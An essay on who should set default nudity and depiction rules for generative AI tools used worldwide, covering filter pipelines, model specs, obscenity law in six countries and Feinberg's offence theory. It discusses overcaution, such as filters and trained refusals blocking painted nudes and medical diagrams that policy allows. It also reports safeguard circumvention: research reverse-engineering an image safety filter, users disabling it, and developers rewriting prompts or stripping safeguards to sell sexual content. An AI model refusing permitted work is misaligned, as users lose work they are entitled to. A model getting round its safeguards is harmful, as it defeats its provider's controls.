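# Who should set the default rules on nudity and depiction for AI tools used worldwide

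## What a default content rule is and where it acts

Generative AI tools turn a written request into a picture, a video or text. The largest serve users in most countries through a single app. The provider, the company that trains or runs the model behind the app, writes the rules on what the model will produce. Many of these rules concern nudity, sexual content and pictures of sacred or revered people. Laws, artistic conventions and ideas of modesty on these subjects differ between countries, and often between neighbours, so a provider that sets the same rules for everyone will seem prudish to some users and indecent to others.

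A default content rule is what a tool does with a kind of content when neither the user nor the deploying business has changed a setting. A deploying business is a company that builds its own product on a provider's model, such as a publisher with an illustration tool on its website. Default rules affect the pictures a tool produces even when it refuses nothing. If someone types "a woman at the seaside" and gets a woman in a swimsuit, the swimsuit came from the default, since the user didn't mention one.

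A fixed ban is a refusal that no user or deploying business can switch off. A legal duty comes from a state and binds the provider whatever its own rules allow. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reminds customers in its *Usage policies* (2026) that its rules do not replace legal requirements. A user setting replaces the default with the user's choice, such as a milder or more explicit content level. The same refusal can come from a default, a ban or a law, and the person refused often cannot tell which.

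Five test requests bring out where people disagree:

- a reclining nude in oils, the kind of picture that hangs in many European museums;
- a photorealistic topless woman on a beach, an ordinary sight in some places, but without the cover that paint provides;
- a breast self-examination diagram, which shows the same part of the body for a medical purpose;
- an edit that uncovers the hair of a veiled woman in a photograph, where there may be no nudity in the legal sense but there is a real person who chose to cover herself;
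- a portrait of the Prophet Muhammad, where nobody is undressed and the objection is to the depiction itself.

Rules written with sex in mind have something to say about the beach picture. They hardly touch the unveiling edit or the portrait.

### From the training data to the user's account

A provider can apply a rule at several points between collecting its data and delivering a picture, and a rule at any of these points can block the painted nude.

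The earliest point at which a default content rule can act is the training data. An image model learns from a very large collection of captioned pictures. A provider can use a program called a classifier to score each picture for nudity, then delete those that score high. The model will draw badly, or not at all, whatever is missing from its training data. Filtering can also remove more than the provider intended. When OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from the data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, it found that the word "woman" had become 14% rarer in the captions and the word "man" only 6%. Stability AI filtered the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in the same year and loosened the filter within weeks because it had removed too many harmless pictures. A filter may likewise delete painted nudes, such as Titian's, along with pornography. The tool then accepts a request for a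 painted nude but returns a clumsy body or unrequested drapery, with no message explaining why.

The provider then trains the model to refuse. It shows the model many requests with the responses it wants, including refusals, and the model learns to respond in the same way, but not always. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from its written rules: training lags behind the text, it can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, it never covers every case, and a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a model trained to refuse many pornographic requests containing the word "nude" may also refuse the oil painting.

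A prompt filter sits outside the model and checks the request before the model generates an image. The crudest version is a list of forbidden words, which cannot distinguish a nude oil painting from nude-coloured lipstick. A classifier that analyses the whole sentence is more accurate, but it still has no information beyond that sentence.

The last check in the pipeline is on the finished image. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) reverse-engineers one such filter. It converts the new image into a list of numbers and compares it with 17 stored lists, each representing an unwanted concept. If the cosine similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black square. Stability AI had published the numbers but not the words behind them. The researchers worked out the words and found that they concerned sex,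 while violent images passed. Such a filter measures resemblance, and a painted nude resembles a real one, so whether the painting gets through depends on where somebody set the threshold.

The deploying business can add its own settings. In its 2025 documentation for the image model Imagen, Google offered these customers a setting that allowed pictures of no people, adults only, or people of any age. It did not offer the last option in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa. A business can add restrictions, such as blocking painted nudes in a children's colouring-book app, but it cannot allow images that the provider's own check blocks, even in a museum's teaching app.

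Finally, the rule can depend on the user's account settings, which may include a chosen content level or an age. The same request for a nude can therefore fall under different rules for a 17-year-old and a 40-year-old. In December 2025, OpenAI told its models to take extra care with under-18s over sexualized roleplay and explicit content (*Updating Model Spec with teen protections*). It revised its principles for teenagers again in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), and its October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, includes a separate evaluation for users under 18.

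The painted nude has to pass all of these points, and small error rates add up. If four independent checks each let through 95% of legitimate requests, about 81% pass all four (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Real checks wrongly block some of the same requests, so the true loss is probably smaller, but the tool as a whole will still be stricter than any single rule in it.

| Where the rule acts | Can it differ by country or user? | What happens once the weights are public |
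|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | No, unless the provider trains a second model | The gap remains until someone trains the missing content back in |
| Training to refuse | Partly: a model can follow an instruction that states the user's age or country | The tendency remains, but further training can remove it |
| Prompt filter | Yes | Whoever runs the model can leave it out |
| Check on the finished image | Yes | Whoever runs the model can leave it out |
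| Deploying business's settings | Yes, product by product | Each business builds its own, or none |
| User's account settings | Yes | There is no account with the provider |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machine. Once the weights are published, the provider no longer sees the request, the user or the country, so it can't vary a rule by country or check a user's age. Stable Diffusion came with an image filter, but users could disable it by editing the code. Defaults set in training are harder to remove. The most durable of these is the choice of training data, but it is also the least precise and is the same in every country. A licence can still forbid certain uses, but enforcing it takes legal action after the misuse has happened.

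### How providers layer their written rules

OpenAI publishes the rules its models are meant to follow in the Model Spec. It announced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that it had placed the February 2025 version in the public domain, so other providers can copy it. According to AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, that version had a single "platform" level at the top, above developers, users and guidelines.

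By October 2025, OpenAI (2025) had split the top level into root rules, which nothing can override, and system rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by user characteristics such as age. Below these come the instructions of developers (OpenAI's word for deploying businesses), then those of users, and last the guidelines, which context alone can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing without mentioning it.

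OpenAI also sorted unwelcome content into classes. The prohibited class contained only sexual content involving minors, under a root rule that covers fiction too. The model could not produce restricted content, such as weapons instructions and sensitive personal data, unless a user supplied the material and wanted it translated, summarized or otherwise reworked. Sensitive content included erotica and gore, which the model should not produce "except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts" where it is appropriate. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user requests a steamy story about two people on a train, and the model should write it without the explicit detail. The model should give a factual answer to a blunt question about what happens in intercourse.

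The erotica rule was a fixed ban with built-in exceptions. OpenAI set it at system level, so only OpenAI could lift it, not users or deploying businesses. In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring a "grown-up mode".

Among the test requests, the reclining nude need not be erotica, and the artistic context covers it even if someone reads it that way. The breast diagram passes as medical. The beach picture is harder, because sunbathing is not a sexual act and the wording leaves open whether photorealistic bare breasts count as erotica. The sensitive class does not help with the unveiling edit or the portrait of the Prophet. The root rules on privacy and hateful content come nearer, but the privacy rule mainly covers disclosing information about people, and a respectful portrait does not demean anybody in the way the hate rule describes. The written scheme leaves both requests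 to the model's judgement or to some other part of the product.

OpenAI points out that the Spec covers the model, not the whole product. The product also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. One complaint on OpenAI's user forum, titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No.*, asks the company to stop sterilizing art. A single thread doesn't show how often the model refuses what the policy allows, but such complaints are to be expected when a permissive written policy is combined with several separate checks.

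The 2025 text also limits localization, the practice of applying different rules by country. OpenAI promised that in its own consumer products, localization would never override a principle above guideline level, except to comply with the law. Taken at face value, this means ChatGPT could not drop the artistic exception in one country merely because many people there dislike nudes, or permit erotica in another because people there do not mind it. If the law requires the model to omit material, the model must tell the user what type of material is missing and why. The promise is in slight tension with the system level, which exists so that OpenAI can vary its rules. OpenAI gives age as its example of a reason to vary them and does not mention local taste.

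On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The change relevant to nudity and depiction is a new default of following relevant social norms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports this default and an explanation of "care" that includes social and professional norms. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, also lists social norms among the additions and mentions no change to the treatment of sexual content. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged and the red-line principles, including the limit on localization,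 entirely unchanged.

OpenAI uses "default" to mean a starting point that users or developers can override. So the new principle can plausibly affect details the user left open, such as the cut of a swimsuit, but it cannot permit what a system rule forbids. KIberblick adds that a preference the model has inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. If the model has gathered from earlier chats that a user is devout, it may dress the figures more modestly, but it should still paint a nude when she plainly asks for one. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach anyone what to do in difficult cases. Conflicting norms of modesty are one such case, as when a user in Jakarta wants a picture of a beach in Nice and it is unclear which society's norms are relevant.

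Anthropic uses a similar system for its Claude models, with fewer written levels. Under the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic sets the outer bounds, operators (the businesses deploying Claude) can expand or restrict the default behaviours within them, and users can adjust further within what the operator allows. Neither operators nor users can change a short list of hard constraints, one of which covers child sexual abuse material. Anthropic also asks for more scrutiny of instructions that unlock a behaviour than of those that ask for caution, so a business can make Claude more prudish with a sentence but needs a plausible reason to make it franker. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bars sexually explicit content regardless of the operator's instructions.

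OpenAI defends giving wide latitude to businesses that deploy its models by arguing that those that restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. That may be true for an illustration app with ten rivals, but the argument is weaker where every rival runs on the same few models and starts from the same default rules.

### Why the starting point matters if people can change it

People tend to keep the option someone else has chosen for them. Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 studies (73,675 participants) comparing a pre-selected option with one people had to select themselves. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. By the usual conversion, if half of a group would pick an option on their own, roughly 77% end up with it when it is pre-selected. The effect varied widely between studies and was larger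 when people saw the default as a recommendation, or as something they already had and would be giving up.

The true figure is probably lower. In 2022, Maier and colleagues reanalysed a broader set of experiments on "nudges" of all kinds, including defaults, and found that the average effect shrank from 0.43 to 0.04 once they corrected for journals' preference for positive results. The pooled default studies also weren't about image generators. Someone who wants an explicit picture will look for the setting, so the default may delay them only briefly. It should have much more effect on people with no preference, who accept the swimsuit because it came with the picture. A deploying business that never opens the settings page passes the provider's choice on to all its customers, who may not know that a choice exists. And because people read defaults as advice, when a tool covers every body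 by default, users far from the provider's home country also take this as an opinion about what is decent.

### How generating differs from hosting

Most public argument about nudity online has concerned hosts, such as social networks and video sites, which receive pictures that someone else made. A host can see the picture, who posted it, and how the public reacts. It can put the picture behind a warning, restrict it to adults, or take it down and restore it after an appeal.

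A generator applies much of its rule before any picture exists. The prompt filter works only from a phrase, and the same phrase could lead to a solemn figure study or a pin-up. The check on the finished image uses more information, but little of it concerns what the picture is for. The picture then usually goes only to the person who asked for it, so arguments about unwilling viewers, which matter a great deal in disputes over billboards and broadcasts, are weaker at the moment of generation. They apply more strongly if the user posts the picture, but by then the host's rule usually governs it. Generation and publication are not separate in this way when a generator is built into a social network, as when the chatbot Grok posted sexualized edits of real people's photographs in public replies on X.

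The provider of an image generator is also more exposed to criticism than a host is. A host can say it only carried someone else's work, but the provider's own system made the picture, so critics will hold the provider responsible. That gives the provider a reason to refuse in doubtful cases, and its refusals meet little opposition. When a host removes a painting, the painter still has the file and can complain, and newspapers can print the picture and let readers judge. A generator that refuses to make a reclining nude leaves no picture to show anyone, and the user either rewords the request or gives up.

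## How laws define obscenity and pornography

A provider can choose its default rules, but not the criminal laws of the countries where it has users. Legislators wrote most of those laws for people who print, sell or post things, long before a company could produce a picture on request. The laws depend on four concepts that people conflate in everyday speech.

Nudity describes what a picture shows, and in most countries it is not an offence in itself. Indecency covers what a public finds improper. Governments usually restrict where or when indecent material can be shown. American broadcasters, for example, may air indecent programmes only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., though adults can watch the same material online at any time. Pornography is material meant to arouse. Adults can lawfully buy it in the United States and most of Europe, whereas Indonesian law treats pornography itself as a crime.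 Obscenity is sexual material that a state may ban even for adults.

These categories don't fit neatly inside one another. A text-only story can be obscene, and a bare breast in a self-examination diagram is neither indecent nor pornographic.

### The American test

Marvin Miller posted five brochures for illustrated sex books to a restaurant in Newport Beach, California. The manager and his mother opened the envelope and complained to the police. Miller's conviction led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), which still supplies the American definition. A work is obscene only if all three of these hold:

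- the average person, "applying contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, meaning a shameful or morbid interest in sex;
- it shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that the applicable state law specifically defines;
- as a whole, it "lacks serious literary, artistic, political, or scientific value".

The Court's examples of conduct that a state could list were real or simulated sexual acts, masturbation, and "lewd exhibition of the genitals". The topless woman on the beach is doing none of these. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974) the Court added that nudity alone does not make material obscene.

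The jury had judged the brochures by the standards of California, and Miller argued that it should have used national standards. The Court answered that the nation was too big and too diverse for one standard, and that it was "neither realistic nor constitutionally sound" to make Maine or Mississippi accept what Las Vegas tolerates. Local standards do not determine whether a work has serious value, however. Since *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), jurors have had to decide whether a reasonable person would find such value in the work, even if most people in their community would not.

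American obscenity law mainly restricts circulation. It is a crime to knowingly sell, mail or transmit obscene material, or to produce it for distribution, but in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court protected possession at home. Both drawings and text alone can be obscene. It is less clear how a court would treat a company whose model writes an obscene story for one adult who asked for it. The company has transmitted the story, but prosecutors would still have to prove that it knew the character of the material, and a company whose staff never read the story could plausibly deny that.

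### England and the margin of appreciation

In English law, an article is obscene under the Obscene Publications Act 1959 if, taken as a whole, it tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read, see or hear it. The likely readership can therefore determine whether publishing a text is a crime.

In 1971 Richard Handyside published *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish handbook for pupils of about twelve to eighteen, with advice on sex, drugs and dealing with teachers. A London appeal court heard nine expert witnesses for Handyside and seven for the prosecution. It accepted that much of the book was accurate and useful, but upheld his conviction because of passages such as one suggesting to children that they might get good ideas from pornography.

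Handyside then complained that the conviction breached his freedom of expression, but the European Court of Human Rights disagreed in the *Handyside case* (1976). The Court found no "uniform European conception of morals" in the laws of the member states, and thought national authorities were better placed than an international court to judge what morals required locally. The latitude this gives each state is called the margin of appreciation. It is limited because the Court makes the final ruling on whether a restriction is necessary, and because freedom of expression extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb".

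The book had not been prosecuted in Northern Ireland, the Isle of Man or the Channel Islands, and translations circulated freely in most Council of Europe states. Handyside argued that this showed England had no need to ban it. The Court replied that the European Convention on Human Rights permits such restrictions but does not require them, so one state's tolerance of a book does not show that another state was wrong to ban it. By the same reasoning, the English conviction gave Denmark no reason to withdraw the book. The margin of appreciation lets each state judge for its own territory, so it does little to help a company that wants one rule for both Denmark and England.

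The 1959 Act makes people liable if they publish an obscene article or hold one for publication for gain. Making something for oneself is outside the Act, although a separate 2008 law makes it a crime to possess certain violent or otherwise extreme pornographic images. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held in *R v GS* that typing obscene text to a single person in an online chat can count as publication. A chatbot's reply also goes to a single person, so a provider could not safely rely on the exchange being private.

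### Japan, India and Indonesia

Article 175 of Japan's Penal Code makes it an offence to distribute or publicly display obscene documents, pictures or electronic records, or to store them for sale. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine of 2.5 million yen, or both. The code does not define obscenity. In a 1957 case about a translation of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the Supreme Court defined obscene material as material that needlessly stimulates sexual desire, offends the ordinary person's normal sense of sexual shame, and violates good sexual morality.

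The Japanese standard resembles the American "average person", but in Japan judges declare the community standard as a norm, while in the United States jurors find it as a fact. The Japanese judges said that the accepted ideas of society are not an average of individual opinions, and that courts must uphold them even if most people are no longer shocked.

In practice, Japanese enforcement centres on the genitals, which publishers pixelate in both photographs and comics. The beach picture would pass. Drawings have no special protection, and in 2007 the Supreme Court upheld a publisher's conviction over a comic. Making an obscene picture for oneself is not an offence. In April 2025, Tokyo police arrested four people suspected of selling obscene AI-generated posters of nude women, but took no action against the software's provider. A toolmaker could be liable as an accomplice, but Japanese courts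 have set a high bar for that. In 2011 the Supreme Court acquitted the developer of Winny, a file-sharing program that many people used for piracy, because he had not known and accepted that users would infringe copyright on a wide scale.

Section 67 of India's Information Technology Act combines the American and English approaches. It applies to anyone who publishes or transmits electronic material, or causes it to be published or transmitted, if the material is "lascivious or appeals to the prurient interest" or tends to deprave and corrupt its likely audience. A first conviction can bring up to three years in prison. Under Section 67A, the maximum is five years if the material contains a "sexually explicit act or conduct".

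The Supreme Court of India narrowed the definition of obscenity in *Aveek Sarkar v. State of West Bengal* (2014). A sports magazine and a newspaper had reprinted a German magazine's photograph of the tennis player Boris Becker posing nude with his fiancée, the actress Barbara Feltus. Indian courts had previously used the Hicklin test, an English rule from 1868 that judged a work by its effect on the readers most open to corruption. The Supreme Court replaced it with contemporary community standards, as an average person would apply them, and held that a picture of a nude woman is not obscene in itself unless it tends to arouse sexual feeling or reveals an overt sexual desire. It also considered the article's message, a protest against racism. The case concerned the old penal code, but the Court has since applied similar reasoning to section 67. In 2024 it dismissed a prosecution over profanity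 in a web series, holding that swearing is not sexual.

*Aveek Sarkar* is reassuring for anyone publishing the painted nude or the beach picture, though the publishers in that case waited about twenty years for the ruling. It is less reassuring for AI providers, because the words "causes to be transmitted" could describe a company whose model sends a picture to a user. Indian law shields intermediaries from liability for other people's content, but a company would find it hard to claim that protection for a picture its own model generated.

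Indonesia's Law No. 44 of 2008 on Pornography is the broadest of these laws. It defines pornography as pictures, sketches, cartoons, writing, sound, conversation, gestures or any other message that contains obscenity or sexual exploitation and violates the norms of decency in society. Article 4 bans making, distributing or providing pornography that shows, among other things, intercourse, masturbation, or "nudity or an appearance suggesting nudity". The official notes limit the suggestion of nudity to people whose clothing still plainly shows their genitals, but they don't limit plain nudity in the same way, so the beach picture is at real risk of falling under the ban.

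The Indonesian law also covers the widest range of people: makers, sellers, downloaders, possessors, and anyone who funds or facilitates an offence, which could include a provider. Its notes exempt people who make or keep pornography only for themselves, but that exemption can fail once the material becomes public. In 2011 a court in Bandung jailed the singer Nazril Irham, known as Ariel, for three and a half years after private recordings leaked.

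Indonesia's new criminal code took effect in January 2026. It sets a maximum prison sentence of ten years for the main pornography offence, with an exception for art, culture, sport, health and science. Its official notes refer to the standard of society at a given time and place, adding the English phrase "contemporary community standard", but do not specify which society. In 2008, Bali's governor said the province could not carry out the country's pornography law because it clashed with Balinese culture.

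### China and the Alien Chat case

Article 363 of China's Criminal Law makes it a crime to produce, copy, publish, sell or disseminate obscene material for profit. Article 364 covers serious cases of dissemination not for profit. Article 367 defines obscene material as books, films, pictures and other items that concretely depict sexual acts or explicitly promote eroticism, so the definition includes writing as well as images. It excludes medical works and works of artistic value. These articles do not criminalize possessing obscene material or making it privately.

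China also has interim measures specifically for generative AI, in force since August 2023. Companies offering these services to the public in mainland China must not generate obscene content, and they bear the legal responsibility of a producer of online content. These rules are administrative, but two prosecutions showed how criminal courts would treat an AI service.

Alien Chat was a companion app whose users chatted with AI characters. The Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) report *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026) describes the trial court's findings. The developers connected the app to a foreign language model and rewrote the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, until the model would keep producing sexual text. They launched the app in June 2023 and promoted it with a chart of popular characters and rewards for the people who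 wrote them. It reached 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid a total of about 3.63 million yuan.

Police examiners sampled 12,495 stretches of chat from 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of them, about 29%, as obscene. These came from 141 of the 150 users. Sexual chat was clearly not incidental among paying users, but the sample did not include non-paying users, who were far more numerous.

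In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted two developers of producing obscene material for profit, sentencing one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. Both appealed. According to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), the appeal court adjourned its January hearing to await expert opinions on the technology. On 3 December 2026 it upheld the sentences but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating".

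The authorities had disagreed about the charge from the start, as 刘 (2026) reported for the Beijing News in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. The police detained one developer for producing obscene material, prosecutors approved the arrest for producing and disseminating it, and the indictment mentioned only dissemination. The trial court convicted for production alone.

"Producing" is an awkward word for what the chatbot's developers did, because they wrote none of the 3,618 passages. "Disseminating" is awkward too, because each passage went to one user in a private chat. Press reports of the appeal verdict relied on a defendant's family and a defence lawyer and did not include the judges' reasons. If the judges meant that sending a reply to the person who asked for it is dissemination, every provider disseminates whatever its model writes.

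A court in Yuyao, in Zhejiang province, held the developers of an AI service responsible for obscene pictures that its users had requested. *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (法治日报 [Legal Daily], 2026) reports that a programmer at a large games company and five partners removed the safeguards from an existing model and sold sexual chats and pictures through a platform outside China. The service made more than 370,000 still pictures but took in only about 24,000 dollars. The six defendants argued that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that users acted only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over the output. It convicted them of producing obscene material and imposed sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months.

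These sentences look mild by China's usual sentencing standards. Guidance from 2004 starts criminal liability at 200 obscene pictures and places 5,000 in the most serious category, which carries at least ten years in prison. Examiners had found more than 9,000 obscene stills in a sample of 12,500. The judge, Zhu Zhanglin, told the paper that courts should give less weight to totals inflated by one-click generation and should distinguish public circulation from a private exchange with one user.

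HaystackID's *When AI Becomes Accomplice*, a commentary on the first Alien Chat verdict, describes an emerging legal consensus that developers who bypass safeguards for profit commit a crime. Two prosecutions in one country are weak evidence of a consensus. They also offer little guidance on ordinary providers, because the defendants in both cases had set out to defeat another company's safeguards. Zhu said that a general model with content filters is not in itself a criminal tool. A provider whose filter occasionally misses something is in a much better position than the Alien Chat developers, but one that deliberately sold an explicit mode in China would be in a position close to theirs. China has since regulated companion apps directly, and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describes the first rules.

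| Jurisdiction | What makes material unlawful | Who is liable | Making it for oneself | Text and drawings | Provider of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Prurient appeal, patently offensive sexual conduct, no serious value | Knowing distributors; makers who intend to distribute | Generally lawful at home | Both count | Unsettled; knowledge is the obstacle |
| England and Wales | Tendency to "deprave and corrupt" the likely audience | Publishers; people holding it for publication for gain | Outside the 1959 Act | Both count | Unsettled; sending to one person can be publication |
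| Japan | Offends the ordinary person's sense of sexual shame | Distributors, displayers, people storing it for sale | Lawful | Both count | Possible as an accomplice |
| India | "Lascivious", prurient, or tending to deprave and corrupt | Anyone who publishes, transmits or causes transmission | Outside section 67 unless sent | Both count | Arguable under "causes" |
| Indonesia | Violates norms of decency; nudity is on the list | Makers, distributors, downloaders, possessors, facilitators | Exempt if it stays private | Both count, as does conversation | Arguable under "facilitates" |
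| China | Concretely depicts sexual acts or explicitly promotes eroticism | Makers and distributors for profit; other distributors in serious cases | Outside the criminal articles | Both count | Convicted where developers defeated safeguards |

Separate and stricter laws on minors and on non-consensual intimate images apply in addition to everything in the table.

### Which community judges

American courts faced this problem as soon as the web made it cheap to publish everywhere at once. The Supreme Court struck down most of Congress's first law against online indecency. *Ashcroft v. ACLU II*, a commentary published by the Cato Institute, recounts that Congress then wrote a narrower one, the Child Online Protection Act of 1998. It covered commercial websites showing material harmful to minors, as judged by "contemporary community standards". A federal appeals court blocked the Act, reasoning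 that a website can't keep out visitors from stricter communities, so the most puritanical community in the country would set the standard for all.

The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed that reasoning in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2002), and the justices disagreed about which community's standards should apply. Justice Thomas held that people who send material into a community must respect its standards, and that publishers who dislike this can use a medium that lets them target particular communities. Justices O'Connor and Breyer preferred a single national standard for the internet. Justice Kennedy doubted that this would help, because jurors told to apply a national standard would still rely on their own community's views. He also wrote that the Act made a disapproving visitor from elsewhere "the arbiter of propriety on the Web".

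Justice Stevens, the only dissenter, argued that courts had adopted the community standard to protect speakers from the most easily offended members of the public. Online, he said, it had the opposite effect, because a community that wanted to avoid certain material could remove it for everyone.

The Court decided only that relying on community standards did not by itself invalidate the Act. Two years later it kept the Act blocked for other reasons, and which community's standards apply is still unsettled. In 2009 one federal appeals court chose a national standard for obscene e-mail. In 2010 another kept the local standard and upheld the conviction of a California pornographer whom prosecutors had tried in Tampa, Florida.

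Kennedy and Stevens relied on a finding that a web publisher could not control where its pages went. The provider of an AI tool with user accounts can control where its output goes, since it usually knows roughly where each user is. Thomas's view that senders must obey the standards of the places they send to is therefore easier to apply to such a provider than it was to a website in 2002. It is not easier to apply once a model's weights are public, because the developer can no longer tell where people are using the model.

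No supreme court can settle the matter between countries. Suppose someone in Jakarta asks for the topless beach picture, a server in Singapore generates it, and the company is in California. Each place has some claim to jurisdiction, but the server's location is the weakest basis, and courts have been unreceptive to defendants who rely on it. In 2014 Japan's Supreme Court ruled on the case of a man who, with partners, had kept obscene videos on a server in the United States and sold downloads to customers in Japan. He argued that the customers had transferred the videos by clicking and that the site ran abroad. The Court held that he and his partners had distributed the videos and upheld his conviction under Japanese law. Using a platform outside China did not help the Yuyao defendants either.

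That leaves the user's community and the company's. The picture is lawful by Californian standards, and the company may reasonably think that is enough. But Indonesian law still applies to its delivery in Jakarta. Indonesian police can't easily arrest anyone in California, but the government can block the service or act against local staff. In practice, which standard governs depends more on where the company has people and money than on legal theory. If the user then posts the picture for friends in Paris, a third community's standards also become relevant.

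Even when everyone agrees on which place's standards apply, someone has to decide what those standards are. In the United States it may be twelve jurors, and in Japan and India it is judges. In the Alien Chat case it was police examiners, who read a sample of private chats. A jury deciding about a magazine can at least compare it with what local shops openly sell. But the public has not accepted or rejected anything like a picture generated for one person, so whoever judges it has to imagine how the average person would react.

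### Whether the laws share a core

A single global rule would be hard to derive from these laws because they test for different things: sexual conduct, the effect on likely readers, the ordinary person's sense of shame, and bare skin. These do not lie on one scale from mild to explicit. For example, a schoolbook with no explicit pictures failed the English test, while a Japanese publisher can sell scenes of intercourse as long as pixels cover the genitals. Shared wording doesn't produce shared results either. Indian and Indonesian lawmakers and judges adopted the American phrase about community standards, but its meaning depends on what the local public thinks.

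Most material, though, is nowhere near the margins that lawyers argue about. In *Ashcroft*, Thomas observed that the Act's challengers had not produced a single exhibit that would be obscene in some American communities but not in others. Stevens, who disagreed with him about nearly everything else in the case, assumed that the hard-core pornography in an earlier prosecution would be obscene "under any community's standard". On paper, the laws of all six legal systems in the table can apply to sexually explicit material that is sold to the public and has no other merit.

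Thomas and Stevens were comparing American communities, though, and the shared core does not hold in the most permissive countries. Denmark repealed its ban on pornographic pictures for adults in 1969. American prosecutors seldom pursue commercial pornography made by and for adults, even where statutes allow it. A provider that barred everything in the supposed core would refuse material sold openly in much of the world.

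The laws agree more firmly on what is lawful. None of the six treats a breast self-examination diagram as obscene, and all leave some room for an oil painting of a reclining nude. Indonesia differs from most of the others on the beach picture. Obscenity law, like the providers' own rules on sexual content, hardly covers the unveiling edit or the portrait of the Prophet. States that restrict such pictures rely on laws about privacy, image abuse or insult to religion. The laws agree most widely on banning sexual images of children and, increasingly, of adults who did not consent. These bans are based on the harm to the person shown, regardless of what the community thinks of the picture.

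## Harm to the person shown and offence to the viewer

A picture can offend the people who see it, or it can wrong the person it shows. Obscenity law is mostly about offence. Laws on non-consensual intimate images usually depend on whether the person shown consented, which the picture itself doesn't show. A woman who sells nude photographs of herself has agreed to them. If someone uses an AI tool to put a colleague's face on the same body without the colleague's consent, the new picture may be no more explicit than the original, but it wrongs the colleague even if no viewer is offended.

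The painted nude and the topless woman on the beach are invented, so only viewers could complain about those pictures, unless the model has drawn a real person's face. Hardly anyone has grounds to complain about the breast diagram. The edit that removes a woman's veil in a photograph can wrong her. The portrait of the Prophet is harder to classify because the people who object have only seen or heard of it, but many of them would say that it wrongs the Prophet rather than themselves.

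### Feinberg's bus

The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known account of when a state may punish people for offending others, in *Offense to Others* (1985). He defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, such as health, property or reputation. Offence is an unpleasant and usually temporary state of mind, such as disgust, shame or shock, caused by someone else's wrongful conduct. Under his offence principle, preventing serious offence is always a reason for a criminal ban, but a weaker one than preventing harm, and other considerations often outweigh it.

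Feinberg asks readers to imagine riding a crowded bus to an appointment they can't miss. In thirty-one scenes, other passengers get on and do unpleasant things. Some eat revolting food, mourners beat the corpse they are carrying, a young man wears a T-shirt that makes a joke of the crucifixion, and a couple have sex in their seats. Nobody is injured, but Feinberg expects almost every reader to find at least one scene that the law should forbid. The setting matters to the argument because the reader can't get off without missing the appointment.

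He then weighs the offence against the conduct. An offence counts for more if it is intense and lasting and most people would feel it. It counts for less if people can easily avoid it, and for nothing if they agreed to it, as the audience at a strip show did. The conduct counts for more if it is important to the person doing it or has social value, especially as free expression. It counts for less if that person could do it elsewhere or is acting out of spite.

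Suppose an adult asks for the beach picture and looks at it alone. The only viewer consented, and everyone else avoids it without effort. That leaves only the discomfort of people who know that others are generating such pictures. Feinberg thought the law should not punish conduct for causing such discomfort. Someone who is upset by the mere thought of a thing he will never see is upset because he thinks it immoral, and a ban would enforce his morality.

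On Feinberg's account, offence gives a state almost no reason to forbid private generation. It does give a provider a reason to choose its default content rule carefully, because a user who types "a woman at the seaside" and gets bare breasts did not ask for them, and is in a mild version of the bus passenger's position.

Feinberg treated some offences as profound, such as the desecration of a corpse or a sacred symbol. People feel these as an affront to something they hold dear, even if they don't witness them. The portrait of the Prophet can offend in this way. Feinberg still would not have let the state ban a portrait that one willing person views at home. That won't persuade a believer who thinks the depiction is wrong no matter who sees it. Feinberg was also setting limits for a liberal state, while several of the obscenity laws described above come from states that openly enforce morality.

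It is unclear whether a private sexual image harms the real person it shows. Feinberg held that people can be harmed without knowing it, for example by slander behind their backs, but a file that nobody else sees does not damage a reputation. In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman described the "pervert's dilemma". Most people tolerate a private sexual fantasy about an acquaintance and condemn a private deepfake (a realistic fake image or video) of her, yet it is hard to say what separates the two if both stay private. Öhman answers that the wrong can be seen only by considering deepfake pornography as a social practice, which degrades women as a group.

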